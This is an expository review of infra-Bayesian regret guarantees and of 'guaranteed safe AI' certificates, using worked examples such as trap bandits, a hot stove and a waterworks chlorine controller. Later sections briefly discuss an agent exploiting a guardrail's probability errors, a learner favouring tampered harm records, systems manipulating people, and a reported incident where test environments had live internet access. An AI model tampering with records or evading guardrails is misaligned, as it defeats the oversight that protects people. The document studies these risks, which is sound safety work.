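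A line that touches the disc only at its highest point permits a single average outcome, with a reward of 0. If the line moves down by 0.01, it cuts the disc along a short chord and the worst reward falls to about −0.141, so the error in the reward is 14 times the error in the line. If the line moves by only 0.0001, the ratio is 141, and it grows without limit as the movement shrinks. Near such a tangent line, a learner would need an extremely precise estimate of the law to estimate the guaranteed reward accurately.

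Both theorems therefore require every law to cut through the set of outcomes at an angle no smaller than a cutoff. In the disc, $S$ is the sine of the smallest permitted angle between the line and the edge. It is 1 for a line through the centre and about 0.14 for the line at height 0.99. Kosoy and Pathak's algorithm doesn't require $S$ as an input, but their bound contains the factor $(1 + 1/S)^2$, which rises from 4 to 121 when $S$ falls from 1 to 0.1. Kosoy proves lower bounds showing that some dependence on $S$ is unavoidable.

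The cutoff also allows Kosoy and Pathak to prove that small violations of a law do limited damage. For every arm $x$ and average outcome $y$,

$$r(x,y) \;\ge\; v^*(x) - G \cdot \mathrm{dist}\big((1,x,y),\, \mathcal{L}\big),$$

where $v^*(x)$ is the reward that the law guarantees for that arm. When the reward changes by at most 1 per unit of outcome, $G$ is $\sqrt{3}\,(1 + 1/S)$. An average outcome 0.01 away from the law's subspace thus costs at most 0.035 if $S$ is 1, and at most 0.19 if $S$ is 0.1. The reward falls at most in proportion to the distance, much as it did under the total variation bound.

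The lemma compares an arm's reward with the same arm's guarantee, so it does not prove that a learner with a slightly false class of laws has only slightly more regret. Low regret also requires the learner to choose an arm whose guarantee is close to the best, and that choice depends on what she has learned.

The proof that she learns well assumes at this step that the law is true. If it is, every arm's average outcome lies in $\mathcal{L}$ except for noise. The noise in an average of $n$ outcomes shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so each block adds at most a fixed amount to the error in the ellipsoid, however long it lasts. If the true averages lie off the subspace by a constant $\varepsilon$, that part of the error doesn't shrink. A block of $n$ rounds can then add about $n\varepsilon^2$, and all the blocks together about $T\varepsilon^2$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this total is 1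 after 10,000 rounds and 10,000 after a hundred million. With the penalty weight at $\sqrt{T}$, the bound would eventually grow faster than $T$ and guarantee nothing.

A learner who had an upper bound on $\varepsilon$ could choose a different penalty weight. The same steps then seem to yield a shortfall per round roughly proportional to $\varepsilon$, up to a slowly growing logarithmic factor. Kosoy and Pathak do not prove this, though, and the bound on $\varepsilon$ would be a new assumption that the learner could not check from her laws alone.

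### Mistakes that the learner cannot undo

In a bandit game, the learner can always recover from a bad choice by choosing differently in the next round. When actions have lasting effects, some may be traps, meaning that the learner cannot undo their bad consequences.

Suppose a machine has two arms and the player has two laws as hypotheses. Under the first law, pulling arm 1 destroys the machine, while arm 2 pays with a probability of at least 0.4 for as long as the machine works. Under the second, the arms' effects are swapped. Someone who knew the true law could guarantee an average of 0.4 per round, but the player has to choose before she has any evidence, and if she picks the wrong arm, she earns nothing from then on. Even by tossing a coin, she can guarantee an average of only 0.2 per round under either law, so her regret is 0.2 per round and does not shrink however long the game lasts.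 A Bayesian with the corresponding two hypotheses would do no better.

Regret bounds for sequential problems therefore need a condition that rules out traps or limits their effect. Kosoy has argued in an online discussion that something like an absence of traps is enough to make a class of laws learnable, though she accepts that the conditions need more work. Her example is a finite class of laws for a task divided into episodes, with nothing carried over between them. An algorithm such as Exp3 can then treat each law as an arm, follow the policy that law implies for an episode, and observe how well the policy does. Kosoy and Pathak report that Appel and Kosoy have since proved regret bounds for a wider setting that includes reinforcement learning with finitely many states and actions, but without a fast algorithm.

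The bandit theorems don't list the absence of traps as a condition because their laws already imply it. For example, a law that arm 2 pays with a probability of at least 0.4 in every round is false if some earlier pull can destroy the machine. An engineer who applies a bandit theorem with this law has therefore assumed that no pull can destroy the machine.

### The trap-bandit experiment

Aryal and colleagues tested a small infra-Bayesian agent on a two-armed "trap bandit". One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, each pull of the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of a catastrophe that subtracts 1,000 from the reward. The reported regrets are consistent with a catastrophe probability of 0.01 and runs of 100 rounds. With those values, the 0.7 arm in a risky world has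 an expected reward of 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 per pull, compared with 0.3 for the other arm.

The infra-Bayesian agent assigned ordinary probabilities to which arm gave more reward, but none to whether the world was risky, and it took the worst case over the two kinds of world. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesian agents that began with a definite probability of a risky world. The "greedy" Bayesian agents always chose the arm with the highest expected reward. Regret in the table is the shortfall against the best policy for the actual world, a stricter benchmark than the worst-case value in the theorems.

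| True chance of a risky world | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 0.99 | Greedy Bayesian, prior 0.99 | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 0.99 | Greedy Bayesian, prior 0.01 | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 0.01 | Infra-Bayesian | 0.000 | 39.6 | 40 |
| 0.01 | Greedy Bayesian, prior 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |

When most worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent avoided the catastrophe that the Bayesian with the wrong prior suffered, but it did no better than the Bayesian with the right prior. Thompson sampling, in which a Bayesian agent acts on a hypothesis drawn at random from its current beliefs, hardly helped with the wrong prior, leaving the catastrophe rate at 0.645.

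The prior probability of 0.01 for a risky world was also extremely inaccurate. Choosing the higher-reward arm gains 0.4 per pull in a safe world and loses 9.6 in a risky one, so a greedy Bayesian that knows which arm this is should avoid it if it assigns a risky world a probability above 0.04. A prior of 0.05 would have been almost as inaccurate, yet it would have led to caution. The experiment shows that the maximin rule protects against a confident mistake about risk, which can be ruinous, but not that a moderately uncertain Bayesian needs this protection.

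In the mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to high regret. Each pull of the worse arm added 0.4, so its median regret of 39.6 means that in a typical run it used the worse arm in 99 rounds out of 100. The Bayesian agent usually lost almost nothing. Even if it had lost 960 in each of its rare risky runs, those runs would have added only 9.6 to its average regret. Aryal and colleagues report this drawback and acknowledge that their regret bounds remain linear, so regret per round need not shrink over time.

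An agent designed for a low regret bound would have behaved differently. Suppose it held "safe" and "risky" as separate laws and acted on the more promising one until the data refuted it. It would soon settle on the arm that is better under the safe law, because the best expected reward is 0.7 under that law and only 0.3 under the risky one. In a risky world, it would usually stay there until a catastrophe refuted the safe law. That would take about 100 pulls on average and add about 960 in regret. Over a million rounds, this is a loss of about 0.001 per round, so the agent would still satisfy a good regret bound. Over 100 rounds, it would do about as badly as the Bayesian with the wrong prior. If the catastrophe destroyed the machine, the agent would not run long enough for the bound to become useful.

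The trap bandit contains no trap in the strict sense, since the agent faces the same choice after a catastrophe as before. It also does not test a misspecified credal set, because the truth was always in the infra-Bayesian agent's set. That agent's hypotheses included both kinds of world with the correct probabilities, and only a Bayesian agent ever started from a bad assumption. A harder test would have put the trap under the lower-reward arm, which none of the infra-Bayesian agent's hypotheses allowed. The agent would then have chosen that arm for safety and met a catastrophe in more than 60 per cent of 100-round runs.

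## What happens when no informative law is true

If the ignorance law is the only true law in an agent's class, the regret theorems guarantee nothing better than the worst possible outcome, and a very foolish policy can satisfy them. In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, Matolcsi (2023) constructed several such policies to find out how an agent with low regret on every law in its class may behave when the class describes the world badly.

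His examples use losses, so the worst case is the highest expected loss. In each round the agent plays X or Y and then observes a 0 or a 1. Observing a 1 adds 10 to its loss, and observing a 0 adds nothing. Playing Y adds 1 more to the loss than playing X, whatever the agent observes. The agent should always play X because its actions don't affect the observations, though it may not know that they don't.

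### A cue for the worse action

Suppose the agent starts with Y and keeps playing it as long as the observations run 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. At the first break in the pattern, it switches to X for good. If the observations always alternate, it never switches, and it loses an average of 6 per round when it could have lost 5.

This policy can still have low regret on every law in a class. Let each law keep the probability of a 1 between two limits, $a$ and $b$, in every round, whichever action the agent plays. To continue the pattern for $2n$ rounds, the adversary needs $n$ zeros and $n$ ones in the right places, and the probability of getting them is at most

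$$(1-a)^n\, b^n.$$

If $b$ is at most 0.99, the pattern breaks before long. The agent plays Y for no more than 200 rounds on average, even in an endless game, which is a negligible loss per round. If $b$ is above 0.99, the adversary may be able to keep the pattern going, but it can do more damage in another way. The pattern costs the agent 6 per round, while sending a 1 as often as the law allows costs it at least 9.9. The policy's worst case is therefore almost the same as that of always playing X. (The cut-off of 0.99 is Matolcsi's, and it is generous. An exact calculation gives a total regret of at most about 2.2 under any of these laws, however long the game.)

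In the alternating world, each observation is certain given the ones before it, so the only true law in the class is the ignorance law, which has limits of 0 and 1. This law guarantees only that the agent can keep its loss to 10 per round. The policy's loss of 6 is well within this limit, so it doesn't contradict any theorem.

The agent would still fail if the world were slightly noisy. Matolcsi describes a more tolerant version of the policy, which plays Y if, after $n$ rounds, the numbers of 0s and 1s differ by at most $\sqrt{n}$ and at most $\sqrt{n}$ observations have repeated the one before. A world that alternates with a few exceptions also makes this version play Y.

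His argument assumes that every law sets the same limits for both actions. Suppose instead that a law sets no limits after Y but keeps the probability of a 1 at or below 0.5 after X. An agent that knew this law could hold its loss to 5 per round by playing X. The adversary could keep the pattern going against the foolish policy, which would then lose 6 per round and have high regret.

But the failure returns if the policy changes slightly. The agent now tries X occasionally, only in rounds where the pattern has a 1, and starts using a competent learning algorithm if the pattern breaks. Under the new law, each trial of X has at least a 50% chance of breaking the pattern. In the alternating world, an unfavorable 1 follows every trial of X, and the agent goes back to Y.

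Matolcsi finds his own example somewhat contrived, since there is no obvious reason anyone would end up with an agent like this. But a theorem that low regret ensures sensible behaviour would have to hold for every low-regret policy, however odd.

### A partial law that is tight enough

Matolcsi eliminates this particular failure by using a broader class of laws, those that a machine with finitely many states can express. The machine's current state and the agent's action limit the distribution of the next state, and each state produces a fixed observation. Kosoy proved that an agent can learn a class of such laws if it can get from any state to any other whatever the adversary does, a condition that excludes traps. A two-state machine can express the alternating pattern. Under that law, always playing X loses 5 per round, so the policy that loses 6 has a regret of 1 per round.

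The agent could still have the same weakness for a more complicated sequence. A number is square-free if no square larger than 1 divides it, so 6 is square-free but 8 is not. Suppose the observation is 1 in rounds whose number is square-free and 0 in the rest. No finite-state machine produces exactly this sequence. If a Bayesian agent's hypotheses are all ordinary finite-state machines, each one gives a long stretch of the sequence an extremely low probability. The agent can therefore have low regret on all of them and still play Y whenever it sees the sequence.

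An infra-Bayesian agent can use a law that describes only part of the sequence. No multiple of 4 or 9 is square-free, so the observation is 0 in all those rounds. A law can require this and leave the other rounds open. It fixes 1/4 + 1/9 − 1/36 = 1/3 of the observations. If the agent always plays X, the adversary's best response is to send a 1 in all the remaining rounds, which costs the agent

$$10 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \approx 6.67 \text{ per round.}$$

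The long-run share of square-free numbers is $6/\pi^2$, or about 0.608. If the agent plays Y whenever it sees the square-free sequence, the adversary can send that sequence instead and cost it

$$10 \times 0.608 + 1 \approx 7.08 \text{ per round.}$$

The adversary gives up a few 1s but gains more by provoking Y. The foolish policy therefore has regret of at least 0.41 per round under this law, so an agent with low regret under the law cannot follow the policy.

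The protection depends on how tight the law is. In the square-free world, an agent that always plays X loses 6.08 per round. The gap between this loss and the law's guarantee is the share of rounds in which the agent could play Y and still meet the guarantee.

| Rounds in which the law requires a 0 | Guaranteed maximum loss per round | Share of rounds in which the agent may play Y |
|---|---|---|
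| Multiples of 4 | 7.5 | 100% |
| Multiples of 4 or 9 | 6.67 | 59% |
| Multiples of 4, 9 or 25 | 6.4 | 32% |
| Multiples of 4, 9, 25 or 49 | 6.27 | 19% |

The law about multiples of 4 is true but too loose to help, because the agent can play Y in every round and still do better than the law guarantees. A law that also covers the multiples of 9 rules that out but still permits Y in more than half of all rounds. An agent that learned every law in this series would eventually have to give up Y almost entirely. But the number of states needed to represent the laws grows quickly. A machine that keeps count of the rounds needs 36 states for the second law in the table and 44,100 for the last.

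As Matolcsi understands it, the main hope of infra-Bayesian learning is to find a class of laws small enough for the agent to handle that still approximates every world the agent can be expected to meet. He calls this promising but asks what "expected to meet" could mean.

Some simple sequences have no useful approximation in this class. One example is the coin sequence whose runs double in length, with heads counted as 1. Any finite-state law that is true of this sequence must permit runs of 1s of every length. Because the machine has finitely many states, it must contain a loop that produces only 1s, and the adversary can keep it there forever. Every true law in the class therefore guarantees only that the agent loses at most 10 per round. Playing Y throughout loses less than 8 per round in the long run, so the guarantee does not rule it out.

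### False promises

Requiring the agent to be optimal for its prior, and not merely to have low regret, helps if the agent knows that its actions don't affect the observations. Such a Bayes-optimal agent never plays Y, as long as at least one of its hypotheses gives every finite sequence some probability, because replacing any Y with X would lower its expected loss. Matolcsi's third example relies on an agent that doesn't know its actions have no effect on the observations.

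The agent tries both actions and finds no difference. Then it notices that the 0s and 1s spell out an offer in Morse code of 1,000 rounds of 0s if the agent plays Y until round 1,000. The agent complies, but the 0s do not arrive. A new message contains an apology and the same offer for round 10,000.

Suppose the agent's prior gives fairly high probability to a series of hypotheses, one for each deadline, under which the message is honest. Suppose also that the message is very unlikely under all its other hypotheses. Each new message then makes the next honest hypothesis at least 50 per cent probable. In Matolcsi's calculation, an agent in round $t$ can pay 1 now for an even chance of saving 10 in round $10t$. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, the offer is attractive as long as

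$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 10 \times \gamma^{9t} > 1, \quad \text{or roughly} \quad t < \frac{\ln 5}{9(1-\gamma)}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9999$, the agent has an effective lifespan of about 10,000 rounds and keeps complying for about the first 1,800. A more patient agent complies for proportionally longer, so its regret per round doesn't shrink. The agent's hypothesis class is learnable and none of its hypotheses contains a trap, but the class doesn't include the world where the lying continues.

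An infra-Bayesian agent can fall for the same trick. Suppose it gives high prior weight to laws that force the adversary to send the message and keep the promise, and little or no weight to laws that require a message without the reward. Under a law that leaves the adversary free, the worst case is a constant stream of 1s with no message, so the agent's response to a message does not affect its plan's score. Only the laws that enforce the promise affect the choice, and Y scores better under those laws.

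A prior that favours simple laws might prevent this, because a law that rewards X after the message is about as simple as one that rewards Y. But Matolcsi suspects that a simplicity prior would help a Bayesian in much the same way. If so, this remedy is not a reason to use laws.

Even the Bayesian case is only partly understood. The 2011 theorem of Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane covers sequences in which every even bit is 0. They left open whether the forecast converges to 0.8 when each even bit is independently 0 with probability 0.8. Their forecaster also takes no actions, so the theorem does not apply to an agent that gives up something now for a promised reward.

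### The hot stove

Part of the motivation for infra-Bayesianism was that people can learn not to touch a hot stove while knowing very little about the rest of the world. Matolcsi argues that low regret does not ensure that an agent learns even this. Suppose the agent loses 1 each time it touches the stove, and its law allows losses of up to 10 per round from everything else. If it actually loses only 3 per round from everything else, it can touch the stove in every round and still have low regret, because its total loss of 4 per round is less than the 10 it could lose in the worst case without touching the stove.

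In Matolcsi's story, the agent believes that an evil deity controls everything its laws leave open, and it blames the deity for the rain and a stubbed toe. Then the rain stops and it finds a coin. Its laws do not account for so much good luck, so it has no plan for what to do next, and it celebrates by touching the stove. Matolcsi admits that the story is a little unfair, since the problem arises only if enough good things happen that no law in the class explains.

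The best repair he had heard of is to add many laws, each setting a different limit on the average cost of everything apart from the stove. The difficulty is choosing the averaging period. A law could require at least 35 good observations in every 100 rounds, for example, but a world with ever longer runs of bad observations violates every such law.

A limit on the agent's lifetime average would avoid that problem, but it would have to depend on the discount factor $\gamma$, and laws that depend on $\gamma$ can make learning impossible. Matolcsi imagines a law under which the stove burns the agent at most $1/(2(1-\gamma))$ times and then turns things to gold. With $\gamma = 0.9999$, that is up to 5,000 burns, or half the agent's effective lifespan. The agent may miss a fortune if it doesn't test the law, but if it does and the law is false, it spends half its life being burned. Making the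 agent more patient doesn't help, because the number of burns grows with its lifespan.

In the comments on the post, Kosoy objected that the agent touches the stove because it is exploring, which every learner must do. She compared it to early experimenters with chemicals, who may have looked foolish but whose work led to fertilisers and medicines. Matolcsi answered that his agent had already burned its hand many times, and that a change in the weather shouldn't remove its reason to stay away. Kosoy accepted that the regret bound doesn't rule out touching the stove. Exploration explains an occasional touch well, but the guarantee would also permit touching the stove in every round.

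Kosoy has also defended judging an agent by its total loss. Suppose an agent must predict a sequence in which every fourth bit is 0. Low regret ensures that it gets about a quarter of all bits right, but these need not be the fourth ones. If the sequence is the square-free one, the agent could guess 1 every time and be right in 61 per cent of rounds while getting every fourth bit wrong. Kosoy did not see this as a fault, arguing that overall success is what matters and that a wrong guess in one place might make other bits easier to predict. This defence is reasonable when the guaranteed total is good, but when only the ignorance law is true, an agent can meet the guarantee and still do very badly.

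### A stronger requirement

Kosoy's main reply was that a natural learning algorithm would not behave like Matolcsi's agent. She was thinking of methods like UCB (upper confidence bound), a standard bandit algorithm that favours options that could still turn out well. An infra-Bayesian version of UCB would occasionally choose a hypothesis that fits the observations and follow that hypothesis's best policy. It would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis made touching it worthwhile.

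She added the condition that the agent's policy must be reasonable, because one law can have many optimal policies. Under some of them, the agent touches the stove after a lucky event. This doesn't make the worst-case outcome any worse, because the lucky event never happens in the worst case.

To exclude such policies, she defined a robustly optimal policy as a limit of policies that are optimal when the law includes a little noise. With noise, good luck sometimes happens even in the worst case, so a policy that responds foolishly to it does worse. She proposed that a learner should converge to the robustly optimal policy for the true law, which is a stricter requirement than low regret. She also conjectured that a Bayes-optimal policy with the same kind of robustness would meet this requirement whenever it can be met.

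She soon withdrew the proposal, writing that "this desideratum makes no sense". Two laws can both be true of the same world if one is a more detailed version of the other, and in general no policy is optimal for both. She then considered requiring only that the learner converge to a robustly optimal policy for some more detailed version of the true law.

Her own example suggests that this requirement is too weak. A bad observation adds a loss of 1 and a good one adds none, while action A adds no loss and action B adds 0.1. If only the ignorance law is true, the sensible policy is always to take A. But the requirement also allows an agent to take B after every good observation, because that would be the right policy under a more detailed law in which B helps to produce more good observations.

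A law that actions don't affect observations would exclude the foolish policy, but Kosoy was unsure whether her requirement would then be consistent. She guessed that it would be if the agent could make random choices hidden from the adversary, but allowing those would undermine the theory's treatment of predictors of the agent's actions, such as Omega. She tentatively suggested that an agent with a rich enough prior may have to touch the stove sometimes, because it can never be certain that touching it has no hidden benefit.

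Matolcsi's examples prove that low regret on a class of laws does not ensure sensible behaviour in every world outside the class. A smaller regret bound wouldn't change this, since an agent can touch the stove in every round without exceeding the loss that its law guarantees. Kosoy's claim that natural algorithms do better is plausible but unproven.

Matolcsi concluded that the guarantees so far are "pretty weak", though better than those of classical learning theory. He thought that a useful class would probably have to be very broad and contain very detailed laws, and he doubted that theory could determine which classes are both detailed enough and realistic. (He set out his wider doubts in a companion post, *A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism*.)

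Kosoy considers it natural to assume that there is a rich prior an agent can compute with. She argues that a version of Solomonoff induction with limited computing power almost qualifies, and fails only because certain problems seem to have no fast solution. She also points to deep learning, where simple algorithms have learned to do well in many different fields. That is good evidence that simple algorithms can learn a great deal, but it doesn't show that they satisfy an infra-Bayesian regret bound or behave sensibly when none of their hypotheses is informative.

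## What a certificate still rests on

An engineer who has to approve a real AI system cannot wait for theorists to answer that question. Suppose the system sets the chlorine dose at a waterworks, and she has proved that the probability of harm is at most 0.001 a year in every model in her credal set $C$:

$$P(H) \le 0.001 \quad \text{for every } P \in C,$$

where $H$ is the event that the chlorine level in the water leaving the plant goes outside fixed limits.

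*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed certificates of this kind for AI systems that could do serious damage. The approach has three components. A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, and may assign a credal set instead of a single distribution to the outcomes of each action. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves, relative to the world model, that the system meets the specification, or bounds the probability that it doesn't. At the waterworks, such a proof leaves at least five premises unproven.

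| Premise | Evidence for it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The true distribution is in the set | Predictions from the set that hold up on new data from the plant | Results that every model in the set makes very unlikely |
| The list of outcomes includes the harms that can occur | Hazard reviews and accident records from similar plants | A single harm that nobody listed |
| The formal definition of harm matches the intended one | Agreement with doctors' judgements on difficult cases | Water that meets the definition of safe but makes people ill |
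| The installed system and its hardware match those in the proof | Inspection, and a check that the installed program is the verified one | A different program version, a faulty sensor or an unrecorded network connection |
| The world does not respond in ways the set excludes | Trials long enough for people to change their habits | Staff or customers who act differently because of the system |

On a broad reading, the inclusion premise covers several of these assumptions, because a distribution over everything that could happen would also describe faulty sensors and changing habits. It is still useful to separate them, because evidence for one may not support another. For example, a year of accurate chlorine forecasts is not evidence that chlorine is the right thing to measure.

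Doubt about the premises can also matter more than the 0.001 bound the engineer has proved. If she is 99 per cent sure of each of the five premises, the chance that at least one is false may be as high as 5 per cent. If she assumes that harm occurs whenever a premise is false, her upper bound on the yearly probability of harm becomes 0.001 + 0.05 = 0.051. A better proof that lowered the 0.001 to 0.000001 would reduce this total only to about 0.050, while raising her confidence in a single premise to 99.5 per cent would reduce it to 0.046.

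### Giving the truth some prior weight

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses data to choose the set. The system is a Bayesian learner whose hypotheses are theories about the world. Before each action, a guardrail finds the highest probability of harm that any credible theory assigns to that action, and blocks the action if that probability exceeds a threshold.

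To decide which theories are credible, the guardrail ranks them from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of that theory and all those above it. Suppose four theories about a proposed chlorine dose remain:

| Theory | Current probability | Share of the total so far | Predicted probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
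| First | 0.60 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.002 |
| Third | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.5 |
| Fourth | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the guardrail keeps the first two theories and puts the risk at 0.002. With $\alpha = 0.05$, it also keeps the third and puts the risk at 0.5. The Bayesian average is about 0.041, so a guardrail with a high $\alpha$ can be less cautious than one that uses the average.

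Bengio and colleagues prove that the true theory stays among the credible ones at all times, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, if

$$\alpha < \delta \times (\text{prior probability of the true theory}).$$

This proves an inclusion premise, but only by assuming another premise about the prior. If the true theory had a prior probability of 0.01 and the engineer accepts a $\delta$ of 0.05, she needs an $\alpha$ below 0.0005. She can't check whether her $\alpha$ is small enough, because she doesn't know which theory is true. If the truth isn't on her list, its prior probability is zero and no positive $\alpha$ is small enough.

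When the data are independent samples from a fixed distribution, a weaker result still holds, in which the probabilities concentrate on the theories with the smallest relative entropy from the truth. But even the closest theory may be badly wrong about rare harms. The engineer who put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a million when it was one in a thousand was close to the truth by this measure, but a guardrail using her model would understate the risk a thousandfold.

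Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated machine with ten arms that explodes if a reward exceeds a threshold, so the most rewarding arms are also the most dangerous. The agent had 1,024 theories with equal prior probabilities, and one of them was always true. The theorem therefore requires an $\alpha$ below about 0.00005 for a $\delta$ of 0.05. The guardrail rejected almost every action when $\alpha$ was close to 0, which prevented most explosions but also kept the agent from earning most of the reward. It rejected few actions when $\alpha$ was close to 1, and the machine often exploded.

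At larger values of $\alpha$, the guardrail overestimated the risk far more often than the theorem guarantees. But it usually underestimated the risk for actions with a true harm probability of one half, so its high overall rate of overestimation came from less dangerous actions. The experiment is useful evidence about the drawbacks of caution, but it doesn't test what happens when the true theory is missing from the set.

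Bengio and colleagues list, as an open problem, finding bounds that need only partial explanations of the data. Such bounds might remove the need for one theory that is right about everything. Infra-Bayesian laws are partial in this sense, though Kosoy and Pathak still assume that the learner's class contains a true law. Another open problem is that a neural network would have to estimate the probabilities, and the agent proposing the actions might learn to exploit its mistakes. Similarly, a player choosing among a hundred arms was drawn to the one misjudged arm without intending to exploit the error.

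### Proving less about more worlds

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A learned simulator that nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom. Causal models that experts have audited rank higher, followed by models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law. The top level uses no world model and requires the specification to hold in every possible world.

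The engineer could reach the top level for the claim that her program never orders more than a certain dose, whatever its sensors report. The inclusion premise cannot fail for this claim, just as the ignorance law cannot be false. But the claim is only about the program's outputs. It doesn't limit the chlorine in the water, because a pump may jam open. To prove anything about the water, she needs a model of the plant.

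Some critics argue that the world is too complex for any model to be accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, while a world model makes those assumptions explicit. Their reply is a fair answer to anyone who would rely on testing alone, since tests also assume that deployment will resemble the trials, but it gives no reason to believe any particular assumption.

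They also argue that if an AI system could carry out complicated plans reliably, as the most worrying scenarios suppose, that would be evidence that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This is less convincing, because a system needs to foresee only the consequences of the plan it chooses, while a certificate has to cover everything the system might do.

### Harms that the model leaves out

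Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to include every potential effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution. The designers of a model of chlorine and bacteria could believe it met this requirement even though it left out household plumbing. If the treatment made the water more corrosive, the water could dissolve lead from old pipes while every reading at the plant stayed within its limits, and more chlorine data would not reveal the problem.

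The dispute over completeness is sharpest for machines that make DNA to order. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that the only way to predict precisely how a new virus would affect people is to simulate it in a whole human body over several years. He notes that a leading simulation in 2022 covered twenty minutes of one very simple cell's life, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, also says the necessary biology is far beyond current knowledge, noting that about 40 per cent of human RNA is still unknown.

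Dalrymple and colleagues describe both a machine that provably cannot produce certain pathogens and a system that would reject any sequence usable for making substances harmful to human health. One commenter cited the first, more modest example to object that Dickson had attacked a stronger claim than the proposals make. But the second example does make the stronger claim, so Dickson had good reason to criticise it.

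The modest version is more feasible because it certifies only that the machine won't make the pathogens on a list, and the list doesn't have to cover every harm. A designer could instead allow only sequences known to be harmless. This would protect against unknown pathogens but make the machine useless for research on new sequences.

### What counts as harm

Even with a complete world model, the engineer needs a definition of harm that she can use in a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with one that scores outcomes from 0 to 1. Under that definition, an action causes harm if it leads to an outcome below some default value and a different action would have led to a better one.

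Suppose one dose gives a neighbourhood unpleasant water, worth 0.6, and another would have given it good water, worth 0.9. If the default is 0.8, the first dose causes harm, but if the default is 0.5, it doesn't. The definition takes the default as an input, so somebody has to decide what people are entitled to expect, which no proof about the plant can settle.

The engineer would probably use a measurable substitute, such as the chlorine level. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that substitutes that track harm well in ordinary conditions may stop doing so when a system optimises for them, a problem known as Goodhart's law. For example, if the specification limits only the hourly average, the controller could send out untreated water for ten minutes and then raise the dose for the other fifty. A search for edge cases might reveal this loophole, but failing to find others would not prove that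 none exist.

A further difficulty arises if the system learns about harm from records. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that predicts actual harm with one that predicts recorded harm. While the recording works, both theories give the data the same probability, so no amount of data can favour the theory of actual harm. If the recording fails, the data come to favour the theory of recorded harm, because it predicts the faulty records better.

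One proposal is to keep both theories in the credible set. If the theory of actual harm also treats tampering with the records as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper. This approach is promising, but it works only if the theory of actual harm had some prior weight and the records have been accurate so far. A sensor that was faulty when installed would give the system wrong data from the start.

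### Is this the machine in the proof?

Dickson uses NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, to illustrate the difference between verified software and a safe machine. Engineers used formal verification to rule out failures caused by flaws in the landing software. They did not prove that the landing would succeed, or that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the program. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20 per cent of the risk to software. On those figures, eliminating every software failure would lower the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent.

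He also asks how anyone can know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. An inspector might have to take it apart to check for manufacturing defects or hidden changes, and a person using a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect the machine at all. He concludes that guarantees about physical systems will require continual inspection.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. They favour building systems from simple verified components, including sensors, memory and processors designed to reveal tampering. This would make it easier to check that the machine matches the proof, though the engineer must still trust that the factory built each component as designed.

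Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed that a misconfiguration had given live internet access to test environments that were assumed to be isolated. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributed the misconfiguration to a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner. Anthropic's first search of the test records missed a further set of runs that also had access. A proof that a system was safe in an isolated environment would still have been valid, but it would not have applied to these tests.

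### A world that reacts

People may also behave differently once a system is in use. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that completes a million test miles safely, but then other drivers get used to such cars and become more aggressive around them. Since powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations, they advise designers to assume that conditions will change.

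The certificate itself can cause such a change. Suppose the waterworks bound of 0.001 assumes that staff test the water by hand every day and catch nine out of ten dosing faults before anyone is harmed. If managers read the certificate and stop the tests to save money, the yearly probability of harm could rise to 0.01. The controller would still work exactly as it had in the trials, so evidence about it would not reveal the increased risk.

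Because people's behaviour is hard to predict, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest verifying the system against every behaviour in a set of possible ones. If the set allows managers to stop the hand tests, the engineer can certify only 0.01. If it also allows staff to do anything, including pouring chemicals into the tank, she may be unable to certify anything useful.

A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply to Dickson, Hatfield-Dodds and others, asked how anyone could build a reliable set of this kind for human psychology. The question matters most for systems that might learn to manipulate people, because such a system would search for reactions its designers had not foreseen.

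### Estimates, guarantees and a change of course

Dickson's broader complaint is that proponents promise guarantees where engineers have only ever had estimates. He took them to be aiming for a failure rate of zero. Agustín Martinez Suñe replied that the specification may itself allow some probability of harm, and he is right, since the proposal's definition explicitly includes bounds on probability. But a certificate that allows a failure rate of 0.001 still depends on all five premises.

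The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began Safeguarded AI, a research programme based on these ideas, in 2024, initially under Dalrymple, but the programme has since changed direction. Its original goals were to show that AI could work in safety-critical settings with mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers".

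In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained why the agency had stopped selecting a team to develop specialised machine learning. General-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon supply many of the necessary abilities anyway.

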